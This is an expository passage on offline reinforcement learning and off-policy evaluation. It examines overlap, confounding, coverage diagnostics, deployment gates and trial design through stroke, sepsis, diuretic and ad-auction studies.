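D'Amour and colleagues study *strict overlap*, which requires everyone's probability of treatment to lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta > 0$. This sounds like a condition on individual patients, but they prove that it also limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ overall. If half of all patients receive the treatment and there are $p$ covariates, the average absolute difference between the two groups' means is at most

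$$\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4\right)}.$$

Here $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariates' covariance matrix within one group, and the bound uses the group where this value is smaller. The value is 1 for independent covariates with a standard deviation of 1. In that case, with $\eta = 0.1$, the average difference can be at most 0.84 standard deviations for 10 covariates, 0.27 for 100 and 0.08 for 1,000. With many covariates, the groups that clinicians treat differently would therefore have to be almost identical. The limit is less strict if the covariates are strongly correlated, for example because many of them measure the same underlying illness.

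These results describe the whole population, so collecting more patients does not reduce the conflict. An analyst can check for violations of strict overlap by training a model to predict the treatment. Under strict overlap with $\eta = 0.1$, no model can predict correctly for more than 90% of patients, so if a model does better on new patients, some treatment probabilities lie outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

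A common remedy is *trimming*, which drops patients whose probability of treatment is extreme. D'Amour and colleagues show that if trimming keeps only patients with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the share left is at most the error rate of the best possible model for predicting treatment, divided by 0.1. If that model is wrong for 2% of patients, at most 20% remain. The estimated effect also applies only to the remaining patients unless the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

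Some covariates are better left out. Which clinician was on duty may be related to survival only through the treatment. If so, including it would reduce overlap without removing any confounding. But this is hard to know, since the best clinicians may work the shifts with the sickest patients.

Other assumptions can ease the conflict. The analyst may assume that treatment depends on only a few of the recorded covariates, that a short summary of them is enough to predict outcomes, or that the treatment effect is constant and can be extended from patients with good overlap to everyone else. The previous section's model was built on the last assumption, and it predicted that 62% of untreated critical patients would survive when the true figure was 10%.

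### An apparent improvement in stroke treatment

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study from August 2026, shows that an estimated improvement can depend on how the reward is defined. It used records of 44,894 patients treated since 2018 at 20 South Korean hospitals. Each patient had two treatment decisions, one soon after the stroke and one at discharge, with six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins to choose from.

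The study learned its main policies with a pessimistic offline algorithm. It evaluated them with *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which fits a value function for a fixed policy without importance weights. The standard reward was based on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death) and divided by six, so a one-point difference in disability changed the reward by 0.167.

The study then adjusted the reward for how ill patients were at the start. It trained a model to predict disability without using treatment data, and based the reward on the difference between actual and predicted outcomes. The fully adjusted reward also penalised early deterioration beyond what a second model predicted.

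| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, three months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Adjusted disability | 0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Adjusted disability and deterioration | 0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
| One-year disability | 0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
| Adjusted one-year disability | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

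The gain of 0.0069 with the standard reward was barely significant, and would not have remained so after correcting for the 14 rewards the study designed. It is only about 4% of one point on the disability scale. After full adjustment, the gain fell to 0.0025, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In the invented drug example, suppose severity is available for predicting survival but is missing from the policy's state. The predicted survival rates, averaged over treated and untreated patients, are 86% for healthy patients and 49% for sick ones. Subtracting these predictions from the observed outcomes makes treated patients look 3.2 points worse off than untreated ones, instead of 19 points better off. The adjusted result correctly shows harm, but it understates the true harm of 5 points by 36%. This happens because treatment and severity are related, so the prediction includes part of the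 treatment's effect. The stroke study estimates that its adjustment removed at most 27% of any real benefit.

That limit may be too low. The study describes the 743 features in its prediction model as baseline features, but its account of how it selected state features suggests that the 743 included disability at discharge. If so, the adjustment could also have removed real benefits of early treatment that had appeared by discharge.

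The drop from 0.0069 to 0.0025 also doesn't measure confounding alone, because the standard reward includes an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery that the adjusted reward lacks, and each reward produced its own policy. In the one-year comparison, the gain disappeared completely. That comparison is cleaner because the final rewards differ only in whether they subtract the average outcome or each patient's predicted outcome.

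If the predictions used only information from before treatment and the evaluation were exact, subtracting the predictions could not change the difference in value between two fixed policies. Both policies start with the same patients, so the same amount is subtracted from each value. A change therefore suggests that FQE did not fully account for how ill the patients were. The policy's state, which had only 421 features, may have lacked information that the prediction model used, or the fitted value function may have been inaccurate.

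A common sensitivity check, the *E-value*, did not reveal this. It measures how strongly a hidden confounder would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which seems very reassuring, but the study argues that the check doesn't apply to recorded severity that distorts the estimate through the reward. The E-value is also hard to interpret because the study calculated it from the gain divided by its standard error. Two other ways of calculating that error gave E-values of about 36 and 302, so the E-value depends heavily on how precise the analyst thinks the estimate is.

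Support failed in this study too. The policy learned from the standard reward had an ESS of 94 patients, or 0.21% of the log, and its largest weight was nearly $10^{15}$. The policy learned from adjusted disability had an ESS of 2.5%, far below the study's 10% minimum. FQE gives an estimate without weights, but it has to extrapolate for rare treatments. Poor support and the lack of comparability between patients are therefore separate faults. Adjusting the reward adds no patients who received the rare treatments, and adding such patients would not make them comparable with everyone else.

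A simpler analysis of statins, with one outcome model for patients who received a statin and another for those who did not, comes closer to separating the two faults. The reward adjustment reduced the estimated benefit by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. Among the 9,900 patients whose estimated probability of receiving a statin was between 0.1 and 0.9, it reduced the benefit by 90%, to 0.0029. Most of the apparent benefit therefore seems to have come from differences in prognosis even where overlap was adequate, unless the adjustment removed much more of the real benefit than the study estimated.

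### Checking whether treatment groups are balanced

A *covariate-balance* check compares the recorded features of patients who received different treatments, after inverse-probability weighting. If the estimated treatment probabilities are right, the weighted groups should have the same average features, apart from chance differences.

In the drug example, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients are healthy. After weighting with the correct treatment probabilities, 0.8 for healthy patients and 0.2 for the rest, 50% of each group is healthy. If the analyst recorded severity but used a probability of 0.5 for everyone, the 60-point gap would remain and reveal the mistake.

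However, the check works only if the log includes severity. Suppose the log contains only the patients' sex, which is unrelated to illness or treatment. Half of each group are women, so the groups are balanced and the estimate is still 77%. The check can therefore miss hidden confounding entirely, although Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) argue in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* that it can also detect it. They describe balance as necessary, but not sufficient, for a valid causal conclusion.

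Their study, from July 2026, applied the check to intensive-care records of sepsis patients, using the same 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs as the studies described earlier. At each four-hour step, they compared groups of patients who had received different sequences of treatment up to that point. On test data, weighting improved balance only for the first two of up to 18 steps. When they considered only the five fluid doses, weighting improved balance for the first four steps. Shortening the records sometimes extended the improvement by one step.

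The number of possible sequences explains part of the difficulty. With 25 treatments, there are 625 possible sequences after two steps and 15,625 after three, so most groups are tiny and their weights are very large. When Spear and colleagues reduced the training data to the size of the test data, weighting helped for fewer steps than it had on the full training data, and for the same number as on the test data. This suggests that the amount of data was a major cause.

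Clipping and self-normalising, two common ways of stabilising the weights, made balance look better than it was. If nearly all the weights reach the clipping limit, they become equal, and the weighted comparison turns into the unweighted one. Self-normalising has a similar effect when only one or two patients remain in each group. Both methods then appear to stop balance from getting worse over time, although the weights are no longer correcting anything.

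Spear and colleagues give two possible explanations for their results. Such studies may have a high risk of bias from hidden confounding or wrong treatment probabilities, or existing balance measures may be too noisy to assess long sequences. They conclude that, in either case, we can't call the existing studies statistically robust.

The second reading has more support, because of both the effect of sample size and a problem with the balance measure. Spear and colleagues divide each difference by its standard error, but they keep a threshold of 0.25 from earlier work that used a different scale. Even between perfectly balanced groups, chance produces an average difference of about 0.8 standard errors, so failing to meet the threshold is weak evidence of bias. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may not apply to their version of the measure, so they also compared balance with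 and without weights.

### Good coverage can still leave too little information

Even without confounding, an algorithm has to estimate the value of each decision from the log. In the stroke study, values read directly from the policy-learning algorithm were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates, across about 450 training runs. Both methods used the same log, so its coverage cannot explain the difference.

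Theorists have asked which conditions guarantee accurate learning from a reasonable amount of data. One condition they have studied is *bounded concentrability*, which limits the occupancy ratio that any policy can produce. Another is *realizability*, which requires the true value function to be among the candidates the algorithm can choose. In ordinary prediction problems with independent examples, realizability with a small number of candidates is usually enough.

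Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these two conditions together are not enough for sequential decisions. They constructed problems with two actions, only two candidate value functions and a concentrability coefficient of at most 16. Even so, the minimum amount of data any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, so a thousandfold increase in states raises it at least tenfold. With less data, the algorithm will choose a clearly worse policy in at least one of the problems.

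Their construction can be described as a choice between two drugs, leaving out the discount on later rewards. Drug A has a known success rate of 37.5%. Drug B puts the patient into one of many intermediate conditions, after which the patient either recovers or does not. The log contains records from all intermediate conditions, including many that drug B never causes. In those conditions, patients either fail to recover or reach a third outcome, whose value the log does not record.

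| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conditions that drug B can cause | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Recovery rate in those conditions | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Rate of the third outcome in other conditions | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of these log records that show recovery | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that show no recovery | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share that show the third outcome | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better drug | A | B |

The worlds produce logs with the same overall frequencies, but they differ in which drug is better. To tell them apart, an algorithm must learn which conditions drug B causes and what happens in them. Each row records one isolated transition, so a row that shows drug B leading to a condition does not show what happened next. To learn that, the algorithm needs another record from the same condition. If the log has 500 records from a million equally common conditions, there is about an 88% chance that no condition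 appears twice.

Coverage is good by the usual definition, because the log includes every state and action that any policy can reach. But the log also contains extra records, and these cause the problem, which Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. If the log contained only conditions that drug B can cause, the drug's recovery rate would be easy to estimate. Realizability also holds. The third outcome's value makes all intermediate conditions equally good within each world, so one candidate function per world is enough.

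A large enough log would let an analyst tell the two worlds apart, because the same conditions would appear repeatedly. More data would not resolve hidden confounding, because the two hospitals in the earlier example would produce the same log at any size.

A second theorem covers logs that a policy, or a mixture of policies, could have produced. The required amount of data then grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the length of the problem. The exponential term is $2^{C/32}$, where $C$ is the limit on the coefficient. This term is only 4 when $C$ is 64, so the bound is weak there, but it is about a million when $C$ is 640. Both theorems concern the hardest problems that satisfy the assumptions, and a typical medical log may be much easier to learn from.

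### Which extra assumptions restore the guarantees?

One standard additional assumption is *Bellman completeness*, which requires that whenever an algorithm such as Q-learning updates a candidate value function, the result is also a candidate. The drug example violates this assumption. In world 1, updating the candidate from world 2 gives a value of 0.25 to the conditions that drug B can cause and 0.75 to the others, but each of the two original candidates gives all conditions the same value. Adding more candidates may not help, because the update of each new candidate must also be in the set.

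Another solution is stronger coverage, where the log includes every state that could follow any state and action, even states no policy would reach. In the drug example, the log would then have to include the third outcome, whose value would immediately reveal which world is true. Foster and colleagues also note that the two original conditions are enough if each action always has the same result in a given state.

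A third approach requires the algorithm's candidates to include the true occupancy ratio as well as the value function. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses this assumption to obtain a guarantee when the log covers only one good policy. But in the drug example, the candidates would have to include a ratio for every set of conditions that drug B might cause. If drug B causes 10 of 20 conditions, there are 184,756 possible sets. The assumption is useful only if the analyst knows enough to exclude most of them.

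Zhan and colleagues' method also penalises policies for moving away from the log. They show why with an example in which two first actions are equally good if the right second action follows, but the log contains the second decision after only one of them. Without the penalty, the algorithm may choose the other one and then have to guess what to do next. Even unlimited data of the same kind would not prevent this.

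Whole trajectories can also help, as some results in Che's survey showed. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, Tkachuk and Weisz (2024) proved that trajectory data make efficient learning possible under bounded concentrability if every policy's value is a linear function of known features. The amount of data needed does not depend on the number of states. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) covers how to evaluate a given policy under similar assumptions.

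*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) shows that without the linear assumption, when the analyst assumes only realizability, whole trajectories do not solve the problem for policy evaluation. An algorithm that can't distinguish certain states effectively merges them, and the concentrability coefficient of the merged problem determines how much data it needs. That coefficient can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even when the original problem's coefficient is small.

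None of the coverage diagnostics tests these assumptions about the value function. The stroke study acknowledges that FQE depends on realizability and that it could not rule out a violation. It suggests fitting several value models and checking whether their estimates differ. A difference would be a useful warning, but models that share a wrong assumption can still produce similar estimates.

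## Can coverage diagnostics justify deploying a learned policy?

Good coverage is only one of the conditions that must hold before a learned policy can replace current practice. Listing the others as premises shows how much passing a coverage check adds to the case for deployment.

### The argument for deployment

The case rests on five premises:

1. The log contains enough decisions like those the policy will make.
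2. The logged outcomes reflect the effects of the actions, not the reasons for choosing them.
3. A trustworthy lower bound on the policy's value lies above the value of current practice.
4. Patients, customers or markets will respond as they did in the log.
5. The people responsible accept the remaining risk.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Match counts, distances, mean weights, effective sample size (ESS) | Missing rows that leave the other weights looking normal |
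| Causal effects | Known randomisation, knowledge of how people chose, covariate balance | Hidden confounders |
| Lower bound | Confidence intervals, comparison of several value models | An error that all the models share |
| Same response | Later logs, live experiments | Reactions that only the new policy provokes |
| Acceptable risk | Estimated harm in each group, ease of reversing the decision | The tolerance itself, which no log can settle |

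The argument fails if any premise is false, and evidence for one premise does not support the others. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of each of the first four premises and treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is about 66%, and certainty about the coverage premise would raise it only to 73%.

A failed check means the log can't justify deployment, but it doesn't show that the policy is harmful. The 60-second holding rule in the bus study had little support in the log, and new simulations still showed an improvement. A passed check can also complete the case for deployment. Suppose a program chose the logged actions at random with known probabilities, users have no reason to react, and the operator can undo a bad choice within a day. Good coverage and a positive lower bound may then be enough to justify a launch, although much of the justification comes from the randomisation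 and the low stakes.

In the running example, the policy with better coverage can be the worse one. Suppose recovery falls as the dose increases for mild patients (90%, 80% and 70% on the low, medium and high dose) and rises for severe patients (50%, 60% and 70%).

| Policy | True recovery rate | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 82.8% | 1,000 |
| Policy A | 78.0% | 290 |
| Policy B | 82.0% | 47 |
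| Low dose for mild patients, current practice for severe ones | 85.6% | 745 |

Policy A has much better coverage than policy B, but it would lower the recovery rate by almost five percentage points. Its coverage makes this drop easier to detect, because the estimate of its recovery rate from the log has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

### A gate with three thresholds

A gate uses diagnostics to decide whether a policy can go forward. Steier gives the theoretical reason for having one: without some limit on how far the policy departs from the log, no algorithm can reliably improve on the logging policy from logged data alone. Running a gate also takes little effort compared with dealing with a failed launch. Fixing the thresholds in advance makes it harder for a team to excuse thin data because the estimated value looks attractive.

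Steier's gate takes the capped ratios between logged and simulated state-action pairs described earlier, and passes a policy only if three conditions hold:

- the ESS is at least 200 at every decision in the sequence;
- the 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30;
- the 95th percentile of the *leverage scores* is at most 0.5.

Otherwise it returns a warning or abstains. Steier describes these thresholds as practical defaults, not theoretical cut-offs, and advises stricter ones where mistakes are more serious.

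A leverage score measures how much a fitted value model depends on a single row. If $x_i$ lists the features of row $i$ and $X$ contains the features of all rows at that decision, the score is

$$\tau_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} x_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that stabilises the fit. With a separate indicator for each state-action pair, a row whose pair occurs $n$ times has a score of $1/(n+\lambda)$. Only a row that is alone in its cell can then exceed 0.5, so the third condition fails only if more than 5% of rows are the sole record of their pair. The formula doesn't include the target policy either, so policies A and B get the same result.

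Policy A passes all three conditions. Policy B fails only on ESS. Its two weights of 100 make up just 0.2% of the rows, so they don't affect the 99th percentile of its weights, which is 1.43. Capping the weights at 30 raises policy B's ESS from 47 to about 251, so it passes the gate even though no patients were added to the data.

In the grid example from the section on sequences, with its log of 5,000 random episodes, the learned policy fails every condition. Its ESS is 74, its 99th-percentile weight is 115, and its 95th-percentile leverage score is 0.81. The leverage score is hard to believe. With a separate indicator for each state-action pair, at least 250 of the 5,000 rows at one decision would have to be the only record of their pair, and a grid with four moves has only 400 pairs. The 200 extra episodes from a slightly randomised version of the policy improve the three figures to 312,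 21 and 0.42, and the policy passes the gate.

Those 200 episodes would almost guarantee a pass on the first two conditions, whatever the policy's quality. If they followed the learned policy exactly, they would make up 1/26 of the enlarged log. Every state-action pair would then occur in the log at least 1/26 as often as under the policy, so no ratio could exceed 26. The average ratio over the policy's decisions, which is roughly the log size divided by the ESS, would also be at most 26, so the ESS would be at least about 200.

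In a hospital, the same step would mean treating 200 patients with a policy that had just failed its safety check. That may be reasonable in a supervised trial, but much of the evidence would then come from the trial itself. The recovery rate could be estimated directly from its 200 outcomes, with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

After the coverage gate, Steier applies a *policy certificate*, an upper bound on how far the policy's value falls short of the best possible policy's. In the grid example, the bound is 0.12, as a fraction of the maximum reward per episode, and the tolerance is 0.15, so the policy is cleared. But a policy can be close to the best one and still be worse than current practice. In the running example, the best policy has a recovery rate of 86% and policy A has a rate of 78%, a shortfall of 0.08. Policy A could therefore pass both checks even though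 deploying it would lower the recovery rate from its current 82.8%.

Steier separately recommends comparing the policy's estimated value with the logging policy's before deployment, which would probably stop policy A. That comparison should be a required stage, since the point of a new policy is to improve on current practice. The coverage checks also lack rigorous finite-sample guarantees when a model has to estimate the ratios. Steier lists this as an open problem, so it is not yet known how often the gate passes a poorly covered policy or rejects a well-covered one.

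### An ESS of 200 or 10% of the log?

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study, sets its minimum ESS as a share of the log, 10%. The two rules can disagree in either direction:

| Case | ESS | Rows or patients | Share | At least 200 | At least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented large log | 290 | 10,000 | 2.9% | Pass | Fail |
| Invented small log | 50 | 200 | 25% | Fail | Pass |
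| Stroke policy, standard reward | 94 | 44,894 | 0.21% | Fail | Fail |
| Stroke policy, adjusted reward | About 1,120 | 44,894 | 2.5% | Pass | Fail |

(The comparison is rough for the stroke policies, because Steier's minimum applies to each decision separately.)

The count is a better guide to precision than the share. If half the patients recover, an ESS of 290 gives a standard error of about 2.9 points, whether the log has 1,000 rows or 10,000. The share reflects how different the two policies are and stays about the same as the log grows. With a million rows, a policy with a share of 2.9% would have an ESS of about 29,000 and still fail the 10% rule.

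A low share is still a useful warning when the analyst has estimated the logging probabilities, because rare decisions then carry much of the weight, and a small error in a small probability can change a weight greatly. This is a reason to examine those probabilities, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right cut-off.

An appendix to the stroke study credits the 10% rule to Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*. Their discussion of weighting sets no minimum ESS. Its rule of thumb is instead that confidence intervals and tests begin to deteriorate once the bias exceeds about 40% of the estimate's standard deviation. The harmful-drug log from the previous section passes both ESS rules, with an ESS of 500 from 1,000 patients, but its bias of 12 points is more than six times the standard error, far above that threshold.

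A better ESS threshold would be based on the precision the decision requires. With an ESS of 200, a 95% interval for a recovery rate near 50% extends about 7 points either way, which is narrow enough to detect a large drop but not a modest improvement. Narrowing it to 2 points either way takes an ESS of about 2,400.

### When can an analyst trust the lower bound?

A lower bound accounts for chance, but it usually assumes that the model behind the estimate is correct. Kang and Schafer simulated what happens when the models are slightly wrong. They estimated an average whose true value was 210 from samples in which about half the outcomes were missing, much as the log lacks outcomes for actions that nobody took. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the variables that determined both the outcomes and which outcomes were missing. The fitted models looked reasonable, and their predictions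 correlated at about 0.9 with those of correct models.

| Estimate, with wrong models | Typical error, 200 cases | Typical error, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 8.35 | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust | 12.96 | 157.21 |
| Outcome model alone | 3.26 | 1.72 |

The root-mean-square error over 1,000 simulated samples grew with the sample size for both estimates that used weights. A few very large weights caused the worst errors, so checking the weights would have caught some of them. Kang and Schafer say that a good analyst would never use the simple weighted estimate if its weights were too extreme. But the median error of the doubly robust estimate also rose, from 3.54 to 5.32, and the median does not depend on how large the worst errors are. Kang and Schafer do not claim that the outcome model would be more accurate in every problem, but their example shows that more data can make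 a weighted estimate worse if the probabilities are wrong.

Steier suggests checking a value model for errors by comparing each predicted value with the logged reward plus the predicted value of the next state. Large differences on held-out data count as a warning, but random outcomes also produce them. If a patient recovers with probability 0.5, a model that correctly predicts 0.5 has a mean squared difference of 0.25. An analyst would have to separate this noise from real error before using the test to decide whether to deploy a policy.

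Choosing among policies weakens the bound further. Suppose a team compares 18 policies that are no better than current practice and computes a one-sided 95% lower bound on each one's improvement. If the errors are independent, there is about a 60% chance that at least one bound is above zero. The chance is probably lower in practice, because policies evaluated on the same log have related errors. The team should still correct for the number of comparisons or test its final choice on separate data.

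Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic about what can be learned from a log. They note that confidence intervals in off-policy evaluation usually depend on modelling assumptions, and that these methods have no principled way to detect when missing support makes an estimate unreliable. Their alternative, SOReL, fits several plausible models of the environment to the log, trains a policy to do well across all of them, and runs the policy in each. The median predicted reward is the estimate of the policy's performance, and the spread of predictions indicates how reliable that estimate is.

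On standard simulated robot tasks, SOReL's average error was less than a quarter that of FQE, the method the stroke study used. The policy's actual performance fell within the predicted range once a separate measure of model error was calibrated. These results are good evidence that an analyst can sometimes predict performance without a live test.

However, the tasks satisfied several premises by design. The same simulator produced the log and ran the final test, so the environment could not change between them, and no hidden factors affected both the robots' actions and their results. In a hospital, all the models would learn from the same confounded records and could give the same wrong answer.

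### An auction rule that passed but did not launch

*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) studies a case where the response premise is the main obstacle. The logs come from online auctions in which advertisers bid to show an ad to a particular visitor. The platform sets a minimum sale price, called the *floor*. A higher floor can raise the price of ads that still sell but can also prevent sales.

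They compared the existing floors with 18 alternatives by *replay*, which recalculates each logged sale under a new floor while keeping the bids fixed. If the bid is below the new floor, the sale is lost. Otherwise the advertiser pays the logged price or the new floor, whichever is higher. The leading alternative raises the floor to at least the 75th percentile of the logged floors, but only when the bid exceeds the existing floor by 100 or more.

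Shekhar and Howard recommend an online test of the rule instead of a launch, even though the replay evidence looks excellent. On the discovery log, which covers 53.3 million auction opportunities over seven days, replay shows a 47.7% increase in revenue per opportunity, with a conservative lower estimate of 45.8%. They then froze the rule and replayed it on a later log of 10.6 million opportunities, where revenue rose by 43.9% with no loss of ads shown.

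For example, suppose an auction's existing floor is 50, the highest bid is 300 and the next-highest is 80, so the winner pays 80. If the 75th percentile is 120, the rule raises the floor to 120 and the winner pays 120 in replay. But the rule applies only because the highest bid is so far above the existing floor. An advertiser that notices this could bid 140 instead, which is less than 100 above that floor, and go back to paying 80, eliminating the entire gain from that auction.

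The later log cannot rule this out, because its advertisers had not faced the new rule either. The 43.9% result shows that the gain persists when the mix of auctions changes, assuming bids stay the same. If advertisers' reactions reduced the replayed revenue by about 32%, they would cancel the 47.7% gain.

Auctions also affect each other. Advertisers have limited budgets, so higher prices in the morning can leave them with less to spend in the afternoon. An ordinary experiment that applies the new floor to a random half of auctions can give misleading results, because both halves draw on the same budgets. Shekhar and Howard propose a *switchback* experiment, in which the market alternates between the old and new rules over time.

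Shekhar and Howard's framework has four possible outcomes: launch, test online, hold or redesign. To launch, a policy must pass checks on replayed revenue, later data, support, the lower estimate, side effects and tolerance of bidders' reactions, and have evidence from a live test that accounts for interactions between auctions. A policy that passes the checks but lacks this live-test evidence goes to online testing. In their comparison, simpler rules based on replay, off-policy estimates or later data selected the same policy, but each would have launched it.

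That comparison shows that the framework changes the decision, but not that the change was right. The framework's rules never allow a launch on logged evidence alone, so the recommendation to test follows from its design. Nobody ran the policy live in the study, and it might have raised revenue by 40%. A test is needed because much is still unknown about how advertisers would respond. They have an obvious incentive to react to this rule, and the log contains no such reactions.

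If no later log is available, the framework's algorithm records that fact but counts the later-data check as passed, which makes the framework less cautious. The algorithm should count the check as missing instead, and the team should decide explicitly whether to proceed without it.

How much this matters outside auctions depends on who can react to the policy. A patient's kidneys do not respond to incentives, but clinicians might, for example by recording severity differently once they know that it triggers a recommendation. New treatments can also change the results of old ones.

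### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

When a check fails for only some decisions, the team can change the policy for those decisions and keep it for the rest. In the running example, policy B's problem is confined to severe patients. Giving mild patients the low dose while clinicians continue to decide for severe ones raises the ESS to 745 and the true recovery rate to 85.6%. The gain over current practice, estimated from the log, is about 2.8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 4.2. That interval relies on the earlier assumption that clinicians chose doses based on severity alone.

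*Safe policy improvement* methods try to do at least as well as the logging policy. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) allows an action only if the log contains a minimum number of cases of it in that state and its estimated value is at least the average under current practice. If no action qualifies, the policy returns DEFER and the clinician decides. With continuous states, the method counts cases of the same action among nearby states.

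With a minimum of 30 cases, the method could not recommend the low dose for a severe patient, even if both severe patients who received it in the log recovered. It could recommend the high dose, which has 160 cases and a recovery rate above the average for severe patients.

Sharma and colleagues compare this with SPIBB, which also changes decisions only where counts are high but needs to know the logging policy. A doctor's exact policy can't be written down, so it has to be estimated, and Sharma and colleagues found that SPIBB did much worse with an estimate. Pessimistic methods have a different weakness. If many patients receive a treatment and do well, but afterwards spread over hundreds of states with few records each, a method that penalises every rare state may reject the treatment even though the log contains plenty of evidence about its overall result.

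Even with a minimum count, a policy can choose an action because of chance. If an action is exactly as good as current practice, its estimated value will be above the average about half the time. With 30 cases and a recovery rate of 50%, it will look at least 18 percentage points better in about one state in 40. A higher minimum makes such errors smaller but leads to more deferrals. Sharma and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the minimum count, not on the number of states and actions, which makes it more useful for large problems.

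Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, show how few changes can remain after such restrictions. They used records from 36,570 hospital stays of patients who needed extra oxygen, and learned a policy for when to give loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. They grouped patients' daily records into 60 states. The final policy left the decision to clinicians in 36 states, recommended the clinicians' majority choice in 22, and differed from it in only two.

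Lee and colleagues deferred for a different reason than Sharma and colleagues. To disrupt clinical work less, they deferred where the choice seemed to make little difference to survival, and they dealt with thin data separately while training the policy. The two rules would defer in different states. Where a rare treatment might save or kill a patient, the choice is important but the data are thin, so only a rule based on data coverage would defer.

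Lee and colleagues trained the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on stays from 2019. Among patients who passed through either of the two states where the policy went against the majority, the estimated death rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a reduction of 1.6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.7). Testing on a later year is better than using a random split because hospital practice and patients can change. The result is still retrospective. Clinicians may have given or withheld the drug for reasons missing from the records, and the later data cannot show how they would respond to the policy's recommendations.

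The remaining questions are easier to investigate when a policy changes few decisions. Specialists can review two states in detail and ask why clinicians chose as they did, but they could not do this for a policy that changed thousands of decisions.

### Bounds, new data and live tests

Before collecting data to fill a gap, an analyst can calculate how much the gap could matter. If mild patients recover 90% of the time on the low dose and we assume nothing about severe patients, policy B's recovery rate lies between 72% and 92%, a range that includes current practice's 82.8%. If specialists are confident that severe patients do no better on the low dose than on the high dose, where 70% recover, policy B can reach at most 86%, only 0.4 points above the version that defers for severe patients.

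Filling the gap would probably not be worth it, because giving 30 severe patients the low dose would lead to about five fewer recoveries than current practice if the true rate is 50%, and the hospital could gain at most 0.4 points. Targeted data collection makes more sense where experts are uncertain and the possible benefit is large. Randomising the choice in those cases, with recorded probabilities, would also remove hidden confounding from the new data.

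Once a policy has passed the offline checks, a team can run it in *shadow mode*, also called a silent trial. The policy receives live data and records what it would recommend, but nobody acts on its recommendations. This reveals faulty data feeds, patients unlike those in the log and states where the policy defers more often than expected. An auction platform can also use the trial to record the probabilities that public logs lack. Where the policy disagrees with current practice, the trial doesn't show what would happen if its recommendation were followed, because the existing process still chooses the action.

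Only a live test provides those outcomes, and the number of patients it needs depends on its design. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the 2.8-point improvement in the running example at the usual 5% significance level. Randomising all patients between current practice and the new policy would require about 2,660 patients in each group, most of whom would get the same treatment either way.

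The hospital could instead ask clinicians for their intended dose first and randomise only when the policy disagrees. In the example this happens for 24% of patients, all of them mild cases. Their recovery rate would be about 78% with the clinicians' choice and 90% with the low dose, so about 150 patients in each group would be enough. Finding those 300 patients would take about 1,250 admissions, compared with 5,320 for the larger trial. This design works well for single decisions. For a sequence of decisions, the hospital may have to assign each patient to one policy for the whole stay, because the first change affects all later states.

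By the same calculation, a trial of the diuretic policy would need about 1,800 stays in each group, counting only patients who pass through the two states where the policy goes against the majority. That assumes the estimated fall from 3.8% to 2.2% is right. If the true benefit is half as large, the trial would need about four to five times as many stays.

A successful trial may still miss rare harms. If none of the 150 patients on the new policy has a fatal reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 2% at 95% confidence. A staged rollout reduces the damage from such harms by starting with a few wards and expanding only while results stay within limits that the team chose before seeing them. The old policy has to remain available so that clinicians can return to it.
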